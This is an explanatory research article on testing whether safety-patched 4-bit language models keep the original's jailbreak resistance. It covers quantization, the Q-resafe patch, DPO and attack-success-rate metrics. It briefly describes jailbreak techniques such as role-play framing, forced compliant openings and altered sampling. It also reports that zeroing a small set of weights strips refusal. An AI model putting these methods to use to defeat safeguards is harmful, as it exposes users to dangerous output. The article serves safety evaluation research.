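# Testing whether a safety-patched quantized language model matches its full-precision original

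## Quantization, refusal and how jailbreak resistance is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its knowledge and behavior are stored in its weights, billions of numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network. Developers normally release a model with 16 bits per weight. Quantization stores these weights in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The smaller copy tends to answer questions about as well as the original, but it may refuse harmful requests less reliably. Researchers have therefore proposed safety patches, which restore refusal by changing the copy or the way it is made.

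The original is the 16-bit model, the quantized model is the copy with rounded weights, and the patched model is the quantized model after a safety patch. Someone who ships a patched model can reasonably rely on the original's safety tests only if the two models match.

### From 16 bits to 4

People quantize models mainly to save memory. Lin, Tang and colleagues note in *AWQ* (2023) that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 16 bits, while one Nvidia B200 chip holds 192 GB. Smaller weights also speed up text generation, because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, to a popular 4-bit format. This shrank the file from about 15 GiB to 4.6 GiB and raised generation speed on a server CPU from 2.8 to 5.1 tokens a second.

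Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different bit patterns and 4 bits allow sixteen. To make the most of so few, a quantizer splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-QAT*, apply a simple symmetric rule to whole channels of weights, and it works the same way for a group. With b bits per weight:

scale = largest absolute weight ÷ (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

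stored code = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

restored weight = scale × stored code

For example, a group might contain the four weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, though real groups typically hold 32 to 128. The scale is 0.1 at 4 bits, where the divisor is 7, and about 0.0055 at 8 bits, where the divisor is 127.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored from 4 bits | Size of error | Restored from 8 bits | Size of error |
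|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.7000 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.02 | −0.3197 | 0.0003 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1102 | 0.0002 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.0386 | 0.0014 |

At 4 bits the smallest weight has vanished. At 8 bits it has lost less than 4 percent of its value.

One large weight increases the rounding error for the other weights in its group. If the first weight were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would rise to 0.4, and both 0.11 and 0.04 would become zero. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason for using small groups, since an outlier then affects only its own group. Smaller groups need more scales, which take up storage. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model usually takes somewhat more than 4 bits per weight.

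Under a standard approximation that Kurt sets out, rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a quantization step of zero, so its variance is the square of the step divided by 12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and quadruples the variance. The error affects every rounded weight, including whichever ones produce refusals.

### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished model, with little or no further training. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) quantized models of 175 billion weights this way in about four hours on one GPU. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while training continues, so the weights can adjust to it. This takes far more compute and needs a workaround, because rounding is a step function and has no usable slope for training to follow.

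The extra effort of quantization-aware training is worthwhile mainly at low bit widths. Liu and colleagues averaged LLaMA-7B's scores on eight common-sense benchmarks. The original model averaged 66.2, and plain rounding of its weights and activations to 8 bits lowered that only to 65.6. With only the weights reduced to 4 bits, the model averaged 63.0 after plain rounding and 64.4 after quantization-aware training.

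Eight names of methods and formats recur in work on quantized models:

- AWQ is a post-training method that protects the weights which multiply large signals. It enlarges them before rounding and shrinks the incoming signal to compensate. Doubling the 0.04 in the example to 0.08 gives code 1 and, after halving, an effective weight of 0.05, so the error drops from 0.04 to 0.01.
- GPTQ is a post-training method that rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the ones still unrounded to cancel the error in each layer's output.
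- AQLM is a post-training method for 2 to 4 bits. *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (2024) introduced it; sums of entries from several lookup tables stand in for groups of weights.
- LLM-QAT is quantization-aware training in which the copy learns to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities on text that the original generated.
- QLoRA freezes a 4-bit model and trains small 16-bit matrices, called adapters, alongside it.
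- LLM.int8() is an 8-bit method that keeps a few signal dimensions with extreme values in higher precision; *LLM.int8()* (2022) treats the handling of such outliers as critical.
- NF4 is the 4-bit number format of QLoRA. Its 16 levels crowd around zero, where most weights lie, and each block of 64 weights shares a scale, according to *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026).
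- GGUF Q4_K_M is a 4-bit format for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It nests small groups inside blocks of 256 weights. Kurt puts it at about 4.5 bits per weight, although the file sizes in the same study imply about 4.9.

QLoRA does not fit neatly into either family. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies safety in quantized models and proposes a patch, classes it as quantization-aware training, but QLoRA's 4-bit weights stay fixed after rounding. Training changes only the adapters, often using new data. A QLoRA copy can therefore differ from the original because of the rounding or the fine-tuning, and a single comparison of the two models cannot show which.

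Calibration data are the example texts that a method uses to set or fine-tune the quantized weights, and methods depend on them to very different degrees. AWQ only measures the average size of the signals on a small sample of pretraining text. GPTQ minimizes the output error on 128 excerpts from randomly crawled websites, each 2,048 tokens long. LLM-QAT trains on about 100,000 samples. Chen and colleagues list AWQ as needing no calibration data, which is true only if the term covers just fine-tuning data.

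Random web text presumably contains few harmful requests and fewer refusals, so a quantizer can score well on it by its own measure and still change the model's refusal behavior. Chen and colleagues similarly explain the safety losses they found when calibrating with harmless data: the procedure is designed to preserve general usefulness, often without accounting for safety.

### How a model learns to refuse, and what a jailbreak does

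A model that has only been pretrained continues text in a likely way and has no strong tendency to refuse anything until safety training adds one. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good replies, which are refusals when the request is harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns their preferences, and developers train the chat model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a second model to score them. The two original models that Chen and colleagues tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, had both gone through instruction tuning and RLHF.

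*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) draws on earlier findings that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply and that a single direction in the model's internal signals mediates it. Each token becomes input for the next, so a reply that opens with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help. When the two openings are almost equally likely, a small change in the weights may determine which one the model produces.

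A jailbreak is a prompt or other manipulation that gets a safety-trained model to carry out a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker may wrap the request in a role-play or order the model to obey without question. If the model runs locally, the attacker can also change how the software picks each token, or write the first words of a compliant reply for the model to continue. A stress test uses such methods to find out how easily the model stops refusing.

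### Attack success rate

The usual measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. A tester chooses N harmful prompts and fixes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), the sampling settings and any forced opening to the reply. A judge then labels the model's reply to each prompt, with Jᵢ = 1 if reply i is harmful and 0 if not.

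ASR = 100% × (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) ÷ N, where n = N

The judge may be a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", a trained classifier, another language model or a person. A lower attack success rate (ASR) means more resistance to jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 0.3% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.2% for the original Gemma-7B-Instruct on AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts. If they scored the whole set, Llama gave one or two harmful answers and Gemma about 48. These figures apply only to the conditions tested. In a stress test that varied the sampling settings, the same 16-bit Llama model reached 29.8% at a temperature of 0.95 (temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens). An ASR means little without its prompts, conditions and judge, and all three must be the same when comparing two models.

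The rate of harmful replies also depends on the labeling rule. Kaya had a language model sort replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent, and counted partial compliance as harmful. Counting only full compliance could not have raised the rates and might have lowered them. Judges also make mistakes, and these distort a comparison when they are more common for one model than for the other.

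Four prompt sets recur in this work. AdvBench contains harmful instructions on subjects including threats, misinformation and cybercrime. SORRY-Bench is a collection of unsafe requests for measuring refusal systematically. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests that use jailbreak tactics seen in real use, and its evaluation set includes 210 harmless requests in the same style. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many of which look alarming, to test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a tester who used only harmful prompts could mistake a useless model for a safe one.

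AdvBench results need some care because developers of repair methods also use the benchmark. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) uses it to identify the weights that matter most for safety. Testing a patched model on AdvBench may therefore reuse prompts that helped shape the patch.

### Whether the original's evaluation still holds

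Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the models that developers evaluated, and Kaya points out that a third party often makes the copy with a single command. People check that the copy is still capable but assume without testing that it still refuses harmful requests.

Capability scores are weak grounds for that trust. Kurt's Q4_K_M copy averaged 69.15 on five benchmarks, against 69.47 for the original. The benchmarks cover mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness, but none measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. Frantar and colleagues also judged their method by accuracy measures, and they called for a separate study of how compression affects secondary properties, particularly bias.

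Earlier safety studies do not identify a safe default either. Al Hakim and colleagues review one study which found that heavy post-training quantization made models more vulnerable, while moderate quantization sometimes made them harder to jailbreak. Another study in the review found that quantized models were more resistant to attacks transferred from other models but less resistant to direct attacks. Al Hakim and colleagues also cite *Q-resafe* as evidence that quantization-aware training damages safety more than post-training methods do, but Chen and colleagues, who wrote that paper, concluded that quantization-aware training generally preserves more safety, provided the fine-tuning data are harmless.

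A safety patch then changes the model again to try to repair refusal. However, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that even slight fine-tuning can weaken the safety of a well-trained 16-bit model.

Suppose a developer measures a 16-bit model's attack success rate (ASR), publishes it, quantizes the model to 4 bits, patches it and ships the result. The published ASR describes a model that users never run. The developer may show that the patched model resists jailbreaks better than the unpatched one, which is evidence that the patch worked to some degree. But whether the published evaluation still holds depends on the gap, which is the patched model's ASR minus the original's in the same stress test, in percentage points. A patch that cuts ASR from 40% to 5% is a large improvement, but if the original's ASR was 1%, a gap of 4 points remains.

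## How Q-resafe patches a quantized model

Chen and colleagues propose Q-resafe, a safety patch that collects replies to the same prompt from the full-precision original and the quantized model, then trains the quantized model to favor the original's reply. Training is meant to change only the weights that a score ranks as most important, and each change is rounded to the quantized model's number format. The patch can start from a model quantized with AWQ, AQLM, LLM-QAT or QLoRA.

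### Building the training pairs

The procedure begins with prompts from the calibration data and handles each one in the same way:

1. The original writes a reply, which gets the label "preferred".
2. The quantized model writes a reply to the same prompt, which gets the label "dispreferred".
3. The prompt and its two replies become one training pair.

The label on each reply depends only on which model wrote it, so no person or judge has to read the replies. This saves the cost of human annotation. Chen and colleagues liken the method to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. They also think the source of the prompts matters fairly little. In one of their main tests, the prompts came from UltraChat, a large collection of harmless conversations.

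In their appendix, Chen and colleagues also mention two GPT-based programs that generated training pairs by playing user and assistant. They do not explain how these pairs relate to the ones from the original and the quantized model. If some preferred replies came from GPT, the patch would partly train the model to resemble GPT.

### Direct preference optimization

The training method is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived from RLHF in *Direct Preference Optimization*. RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

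average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The reward r(y) measures how good reply y is for a given prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

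The best possible model under this objective has a simple form. If P(y) is its probability of giving reply y and P₀(y) is the reference's, then

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

In other words, the best model starts from the reference's probabilities and scales up the replies with high rewards. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is expensive to estimate because it sums over every possible reply. Solving the equation for the reward gives

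r(y) = β × log(P(y) ÷ P₀(y)) + β × log Z

Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options. It assumes that a rater prefers reply a to reply b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels out. With y⁺ for the preferred reply and y⁻ for the dispreferred one, this leaves

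margin = log(P(y⁺) ÷ P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻) ÷ P₀(y⁻))

loss = −log σ(β × margin), averaged over all pairs

Training can lower this loss directly. Each step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the dispreferred one, giving the most weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

In Q-resafe, P comes from the model being patched and P₀ from the quantized model before the patch. The full-precision original does not appear in the formula and influences training only through the text of the preferred replies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model builds the KL constraint into the loss, and Chen and colleagues rely on this constraint to keep the patched model from drifting far. The constraint therefore keeps the patched model close to the unpatched quantized model, whose refusals need repair.

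DPO keeps P rather loosely tied to P₀ at β = 0.01, the value Chen and colleagues list in their appendix. At the start P equals P₀, so the margin is 0 and σ, the weight DPO gives the pair, is 0.5. If training raises the odds of the preferred reply over the dispreferred one by a factor of about 22,000, the margin becomes 10, but the weight falls only to 0.475, so training continues to push almost as hard as before.

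### Low-rank updates

Q-resafe keeps the quantized weight matrices frozen and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to learn a correction to add to them. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, LoRA trains an m × r matrix A and an r × n matrix B, and the correction is their product, AB. When the rank r is small, A and B contain far fewer numbers than the matrix they correct.

Many matrices in Llama-2-7B are 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights each. At rank 128, A and B together contain about 1 million numbers, 6% as many as the matrix. At rank 2,048, they contain 16.8 million, the same number as the matrix.

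In the main text, Chen and colleagues set the rank at 2,048 unless otherwise noted, but their appendix lists 128. The higher rank does not reduce the number of trainable parameters for matrices of this size, so the two settings produce quite different patches. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published results has to guess which rank was used.

### Choosing the weights

To decide which weights to update, Chen and colleagues use the SNIP score. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) devised it in *SNIP* to remove unneeded connections from a network before training, and tested it on image classification. For one weight and one reply, the score is

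score = |weight × gradient|

The loss is −log of the model's probability of giving that reply, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight w to zero moves it by −w, which changes the loss by roughly −w × gradient, so the score estimates the size of that change. A weight of 0.70 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.07, while a weight of 0.04 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.2, so a small weight can matter more than a large one. Q-resafe averages the scores over the calibration data.

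Because the algorithm scores the current quantized weights, any weight that quantization rounded to zero scores zero, whatever its gradient. The algorithm therefore ranks these weights last for repair, even though quantization erased them entirely.

The score also depends on the data. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in Llama-2 chat models twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions, about 3% of the total. Setting these to zero raised ASR from 0 to over 90% and did little damage to general ability. Q-resafe computes a single score on the calibration data and does not exclude weights that also rank high for ordinary instructions. If the data are harmless chats,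 a high-scoring weight matters for ordinary replies and may have little to do with refusal.

Researchers also disagree about whether refusal occupies a separable part of the weights. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), who built the *SafeTune* library for repairing safety after fine-tuning, call the idea contested and cite a study in which safety and capability updates were not linearly separable. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical weights protected a model only against minor changes. They suspect that fine-tuning can create new ways to bypass the original refusal mechanism.

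### Masking and rounding the update

Q-resafe turns the scores into a mask, a grid with a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each weight that should stay fixed. By default, the top 60% of weights get a 1. The set of important weights changes during training, so Q-resafe recomputes the mask every 1,000 steps. A weight that switches from 1 to 0 keeps its earlier changes, so more than 60% of the weights may have changed by the end of training.

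Chen and colleagues describe the masking inconsistently. Their objective applies the mask to the product AB, which would leave every unselected weight unchanged. Their algorithm instead masks A and B separately, then adds the whole rounded product to the weights. Each number in A affects an entire row of the product and each number in B an entire column, so an update aimed at one weight generally also changes others in the same row or column.

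Finally, the procedure rounds the correction:

patched weight = quantized weight + rounded correction

In a group of 4-bit weights with a scale of 0.1, a correction of 0.06 would become 0.1 and a correction of 0.03 would become zero, because corrections smaller than half a step round to zero. A finer scale for the correction would preserve small corrections, but the sum of the weight and the correction would then fall between the levels that the 4-bit group can store. Chen and colleagues do not specify the scale. With either scale, rounding can undo part of what training achieved, so a tester needs to evaluate the rounded model that users will run.

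Chen and colleagues offer a second variant of Q-resafe for methods that involve no fine-tuning, such as AWQ. It skips DPO, finds the high-scoring weights in the original model, keeps them at 16 bits and quantizes the rest. They do not say what share of the weights this variant protects. If the default of 60% applied, a "4-bit" model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of its memory savings.

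### Results with fewer weights and with simpler training

Chen and colleagues ran an ablation, varying the share of weights that may change to find out what that part of the method contributes. They used a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat and one pass through UltraChat. They also measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights that may change | ASR | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
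|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

ASR hardly changes between 100% and 60%, then climbs steeply. Chen and colleagues take the jump to 42.2% as evidence that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial, but 42.2% is the ASR of the unpatched model, since no weights may change in that row. ASR is lowest in the first row, which involves no selection of weights. A fair test of the score would compare the top 60% of weights with a random 60%, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

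In this test, MT-Bench scores rose with the share of weights that could change, even though the mask was also meant to protect usefulness by leaving most weights alone. The mask's clearest benefit is speed, since limiting updates to 60% of the weights cut training from 2.1 to 1.2 GPU hours.

The patched model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench at the default setting, higher than the original's 6.65, so the patch did more than restore the original's behavior.

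A second ablation compared Q-resafe with two simpler methods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and plain DPO, on 4-bit copies of the same model, with two passes through the Alpaca instruction dataset. SFT only trains a model to reproduce good replies. Plain DPO uses both good and bad replies but has no mask.

| Patch | ASR, LLM-QAT copy | ASR, QLoRA copy | GPU hours, LLM-QAT copy | GPU hours, QLoRA copy |
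|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.4% | 26.9% | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Plain DPO | 1.5% | 2.4% | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Plain DPO and Q-resafe are equally safe by this measure. If the ASR covers all 520 AdvBench prompts, 1.5% and 1.6% both come to about eight harmful answers. Most of the improvement over SFT seems to come from training on preferences, and Q-resafe's advantage over plain DPO is that it needs a third to an eighth of the GPU time. The mask cannot explain all of that reduction, because it cut training time by less than half in the first ablation. Other differences between the setups must account for the rest, and Chen and colleagues do not break them down.

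### What the objective guarantees

A low DPO loss means that training has made the preferred reply more likely relative to the dispreferred one, but the preferred reply may still be less likely than before. For example, if training makes the preferred reply 7 times less likely and the dispreferred reply 20,000 times less likely, the loss falls, and the model must now give other replies more often.

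Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can make models refuse less often. They used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals. When two replies are that similar, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other, and the lost probability can move to a harmful answer. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar internal representations raised refusal rates instead.

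Q-resafe is likely to produce many similar pairs, because a quantized model still answers most prompts much as the original does. The low ASRs in the ablations suggest that displacement did not ruin the patch on the prompts tested. But Chen and colleagues do not describe filtering out similar pairs, and the risk may be larger for other models or data. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantized models lose safety during fine-tuning more easily than full-precision models, which is another reason for caution because a patch of this kind is itself fine-tuning.

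Even perfect training would not generally reproduce the original. With unlimited pairs and no limits on how the weights can change, the algebra of DPO implies that the ideal patched model gives each reply a probability proportional to

quantized model's probability × (original's probability ÷ quantized model's probability)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the quantized model's probabilities cancel and the result is exactly the original model. If β is 0.01, the exponent is 100, which greatly magnifies small differences between the two models. The table applies the formula to two invented prompts, each with only two possible replies, a refusal and a harmful answer.

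| | Original refuses | Quantized model refuses | Ideal patch refuses, β = 1 | Ideal patch refuses, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 90% | 60% | 90% | almost always |
| Prompt B | 60% | 65% | 60% | almost never |

On prompt A, the ideal patch is safer than the original. On prompt B, the quantized model happened to refuse slightly more often than the original, and because of that small difference, the ideal patch makes the model comply almost every time. The table shows that a lower loss can move the patched model further from the original. It does not predict how an actual patched model behaves, because real training stops far short of this ideal.

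Prompt B also shows a limit of labeling replies by their source, since the original's reply is preferred even when it is harmful. If the original gives a harmful answer and the quantized model refuses, the pair teaches the patched model to prefer the harmful answer. Gemma-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 9.2% on AdvBench before quantization, so some pairs of this kind would be likely if its calibration data included such requests. Someone who wants the patched model to match the original may accept these pairs, but someone who wants the safest possible model would remove them.

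Chen and colleagues suggest that other well-aligned models, such as GPT, Claude or Mistral, can supply the preferred replies when the original is unavailable. Patching with those replies might lower ASR just as well, but the original would then have no influence on training, so any match between it and the patched model would be a coincidence.

The objective also covers only the prompts in the calibration data. Training on UltraChat conversations doesn't compare how the two models respond to a role-play attack, or how they continue a reply that is forced to begin with a word such as "Sure". Any resistance the patched model has to these attacks must carry over from its training on other prompts. The patched model could refuse a plain harmful request, as the original does, but comply when the same request is part of a role-play.

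## What it can mean for the patched model to match the original

The right way to compare the patched model with the original depends on what people want to do with the result. A company that relies on the original's published attack success rate (ASR) needs the patched model's rate to be about the same. A researcher who studies the patched model to learn how the original fails needs both models to fail on the same prompts.

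### Five definitions of a match

- Non-inferiority means that the patched model is no worse than the original, give or take a margin. With a margin of 3 points, the gap (the patched model's ASR minus the original's) must be below 3. It can be negative by any amount.
- Equivalence means that the two rates are close in both directions, so the gap must lie between −3 and 3 points. The tester fixes this equivalence margin before the test.
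- The same label on each prompt means that the judge never labels the two models' replies differently. A prompt with different labels is discordant, and the share of discordant prompts is the churn. In practice a tester would set a low limit on churn.
- Similar output distributions means that both models give similar probabilities to the possible replies, whatever labels those replies would get.
- Equal refusal without added over-refusal means that the ASRs are equivalent and that the patched model refuses harmless requests no more often than the original, within a second margin. This definition needs a second set of prompts, all harmless.

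The gap and the churn are linked. If only the patched model fails on a share f of the discordant prompts, and only the original fails on the rest, then

gap = churn × (2f − 1)

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) uses the same breakdown for benchmark scores. If churn is 20% and the changes split evenly between better and worse, the gap is zero. If churn is 2% and every change is for the worse, the gap is 2 points. Identical labels therefore guarantee equal rates on the tested prompts, but the rates can also be equal when many labels differ.

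### Three hard cases

Suppose the original gives harmful answers to 40 of 400 harmful prompts, an ASR of 10%, and refuses 5% of harmless requests. Suppose also that the margin is 3 percentage points. The first of three hypothetical patched models refuses everything. The second gives harmful answers to 40 different prompts from the original's 40. The third gives harmful answers to only 16 of the original's 40. The second and third still refuse 5% of harmless requests.

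| Definition | Refuses everything | Fails on 40 other prompts | Fails on 16 of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority | Match | Match | Match |
| Equivalence | No match (gap −10) | Match (gap 0) | No match (gap −6) |
| Same label on each prompt | No match (churn 10%) | No match (churn 20%) | No match (churn 6%) |
| Similar output distributions | No match | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Equal refusal, no added over-refusal | No match | Match | No match |

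All three models pass the non-inferiority test, including the useless one that refuses everything. That model fails the equivalence test only because the original fails fairly often. If the original's ASR were 2%, the gap would be −2 points, which is inside the margin. A test on harmless prompts catches this model whatever the original's ASR, because over-refusal rises from 5% to 100%. Real changes in over-refusal are smaller and can go either way. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports both increases and decreases at 4 bits.

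If the original answers 40 harmful prompts and the patched model answers 40 different ones, the two have the same ASR, but a filter built to block the original's 40 would stop none of the patched model's failures. The new failures might also be more serious. ASR counts an insult and a weapon recipe equally, so a tester who cares about the difference has to compare the rates for each category of harm.

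Whether the third model matches the original depends on the purpose. It is safer on these prompts and no more likely to refuse harmless ones, so most users would welcome it. But it no longer behaves the same way, so a researcher could not use it in place of the original.

A looser version of the fifth definition, which requires non-inferiority on both harmful and harmless prompts, is probably best for someone who wants to rely on the original's safety tests. It accepts the safer model and rejects the useless one. Requiring identical labels is too strict for this purpose, since even the 8-bit copies that Kaya tested received a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts while their rates barely changed.

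### Equal accuracy

Developers usually defend a quantized model by showing that it answers benchmark questions as accurately as the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the individual answers also stayed the same. It compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 2% at most, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Only an 8-bit GPTQ scheme preserved accuracy with few flips.

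Although a model has more ways to get a question wrong than right, the flips cancel because the model is less confident when it is wrong, according to Dutta and colleagues. They measured the gap in probability between the model's top two options on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding changes close decisions more easily, so one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

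Suppose a model with those rates of change had 60 right answers out of 100. Three of those would become wrong, and about 5 of the 40 wrong answers would change. If 2 of those 5 became right, accuracy would drop by only 1 point, even though 5 answers had switched between right and wrong.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found the same pattern in public evaluation records. There were 1,707 comparisons, each between one compressed model and its original on one task. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers changed from right to wrong and another 34 changed from wrong to right.

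Cancellation works differently for refusal. If the original gives harmful answers to 2 of 520 prompts, the patched model can improve on only those 2, so nearly all churn must raise its ASR. Two models with 2 failures each can disagree on at most 4 prompts. Much more can cancel in a hard stress test, where the original fails more often. In Kaya's study, the 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 180 of 400 jailbreak prompts (45%). Another model could also comply with 180 and still receive different labels on as many as 360 prompts.

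A quantized model can also keep its text quality while refusing fewer harmful requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 quantized copies of six models from four families, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Of these copies, 34 used GGUF formats between 8 and 2 bits, five used AWQ and six used GPTQ. Kadadekar used three measures of quality, including BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text. In ten copies, quality held up while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points, though one of the ten met the quality criterion only under a looser limit on quality loss.

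| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S (3-bit) | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | GGUF Q2_K (2-bit) | −2.12 | −11.36 |
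| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K (2-bit) | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The largest losses of refusal are weaker evidence than they appear, because Kadadekar counts any gain in quality as quality preserved. A rise of 8 points means the replies changed a lot, and a tester checking for changes in either direction would have noticed. The five copies whose BERTScore moved by less than 2 points either way are stronger evidence, since their refusal still fell by 12 to 23 points. None of the six Q4_K_M copies is in the table, so the format matters as well as the number of bits.

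A medical test gave a similar result. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its multiple-choice accuracy better than the other models, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits.

### Equal likelihood and similar output distributions

Another common check is how much probability the quantized model gives to a fixed piece of text. Testers often report this as perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability of the tokens rises. Dutta and colleagues point out that if rounding raises the log-probability of some tokens and lowers that of others by the same total amount, perplexity doesn't change, however large the individual changes are.

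Kaya tested a model with half of the rounding error of 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B. The average log-probability of harmless text changed by only 0.005 per token, probably too little for a perplexity check to detect, but compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

A stricter check compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If P(v) is the original's probability for token v and Q(v) is the patched model's, two common measures are

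total variation = ½ × sum over all tokens of |P(v) − Q(v)|

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of P(v) × log(P(v) ÷ Q(v))

Both are zero when the distributions are identical. The table shows them for two invented prompts where the reply can open in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer.

| | Original: refuse / comply | Patched: refuse / comply | Total variation | KL divergence | More likely opening |
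|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 52% / 48% | 48% / 52% | 0.04 | 0.003 | Changes to comply |
| Clear refusal | 95% / 5% | 75% / 25% | 0.20 | 0.144 | Still refuse |

If the software always picks the most likely token, the near tie becomes a harmful answer and the clear refusal remains a refusal, even though the clear refusal's distribution changed far more. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the clear refusal is the bigger problem, because its chance of becoming a harmful answer rises from 5% to 25%. Similar distributions therefore do not guarantee identical labels, and a test with one fixed sampling setting can miss a large change in the distribution.

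Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence had no such fixed relationship, and the same value could mean up to four times as many changed tokens for one combination of model and text as for another. A low KL divergence on one text therefore doesn't guarantee few changed tokens on a different one.

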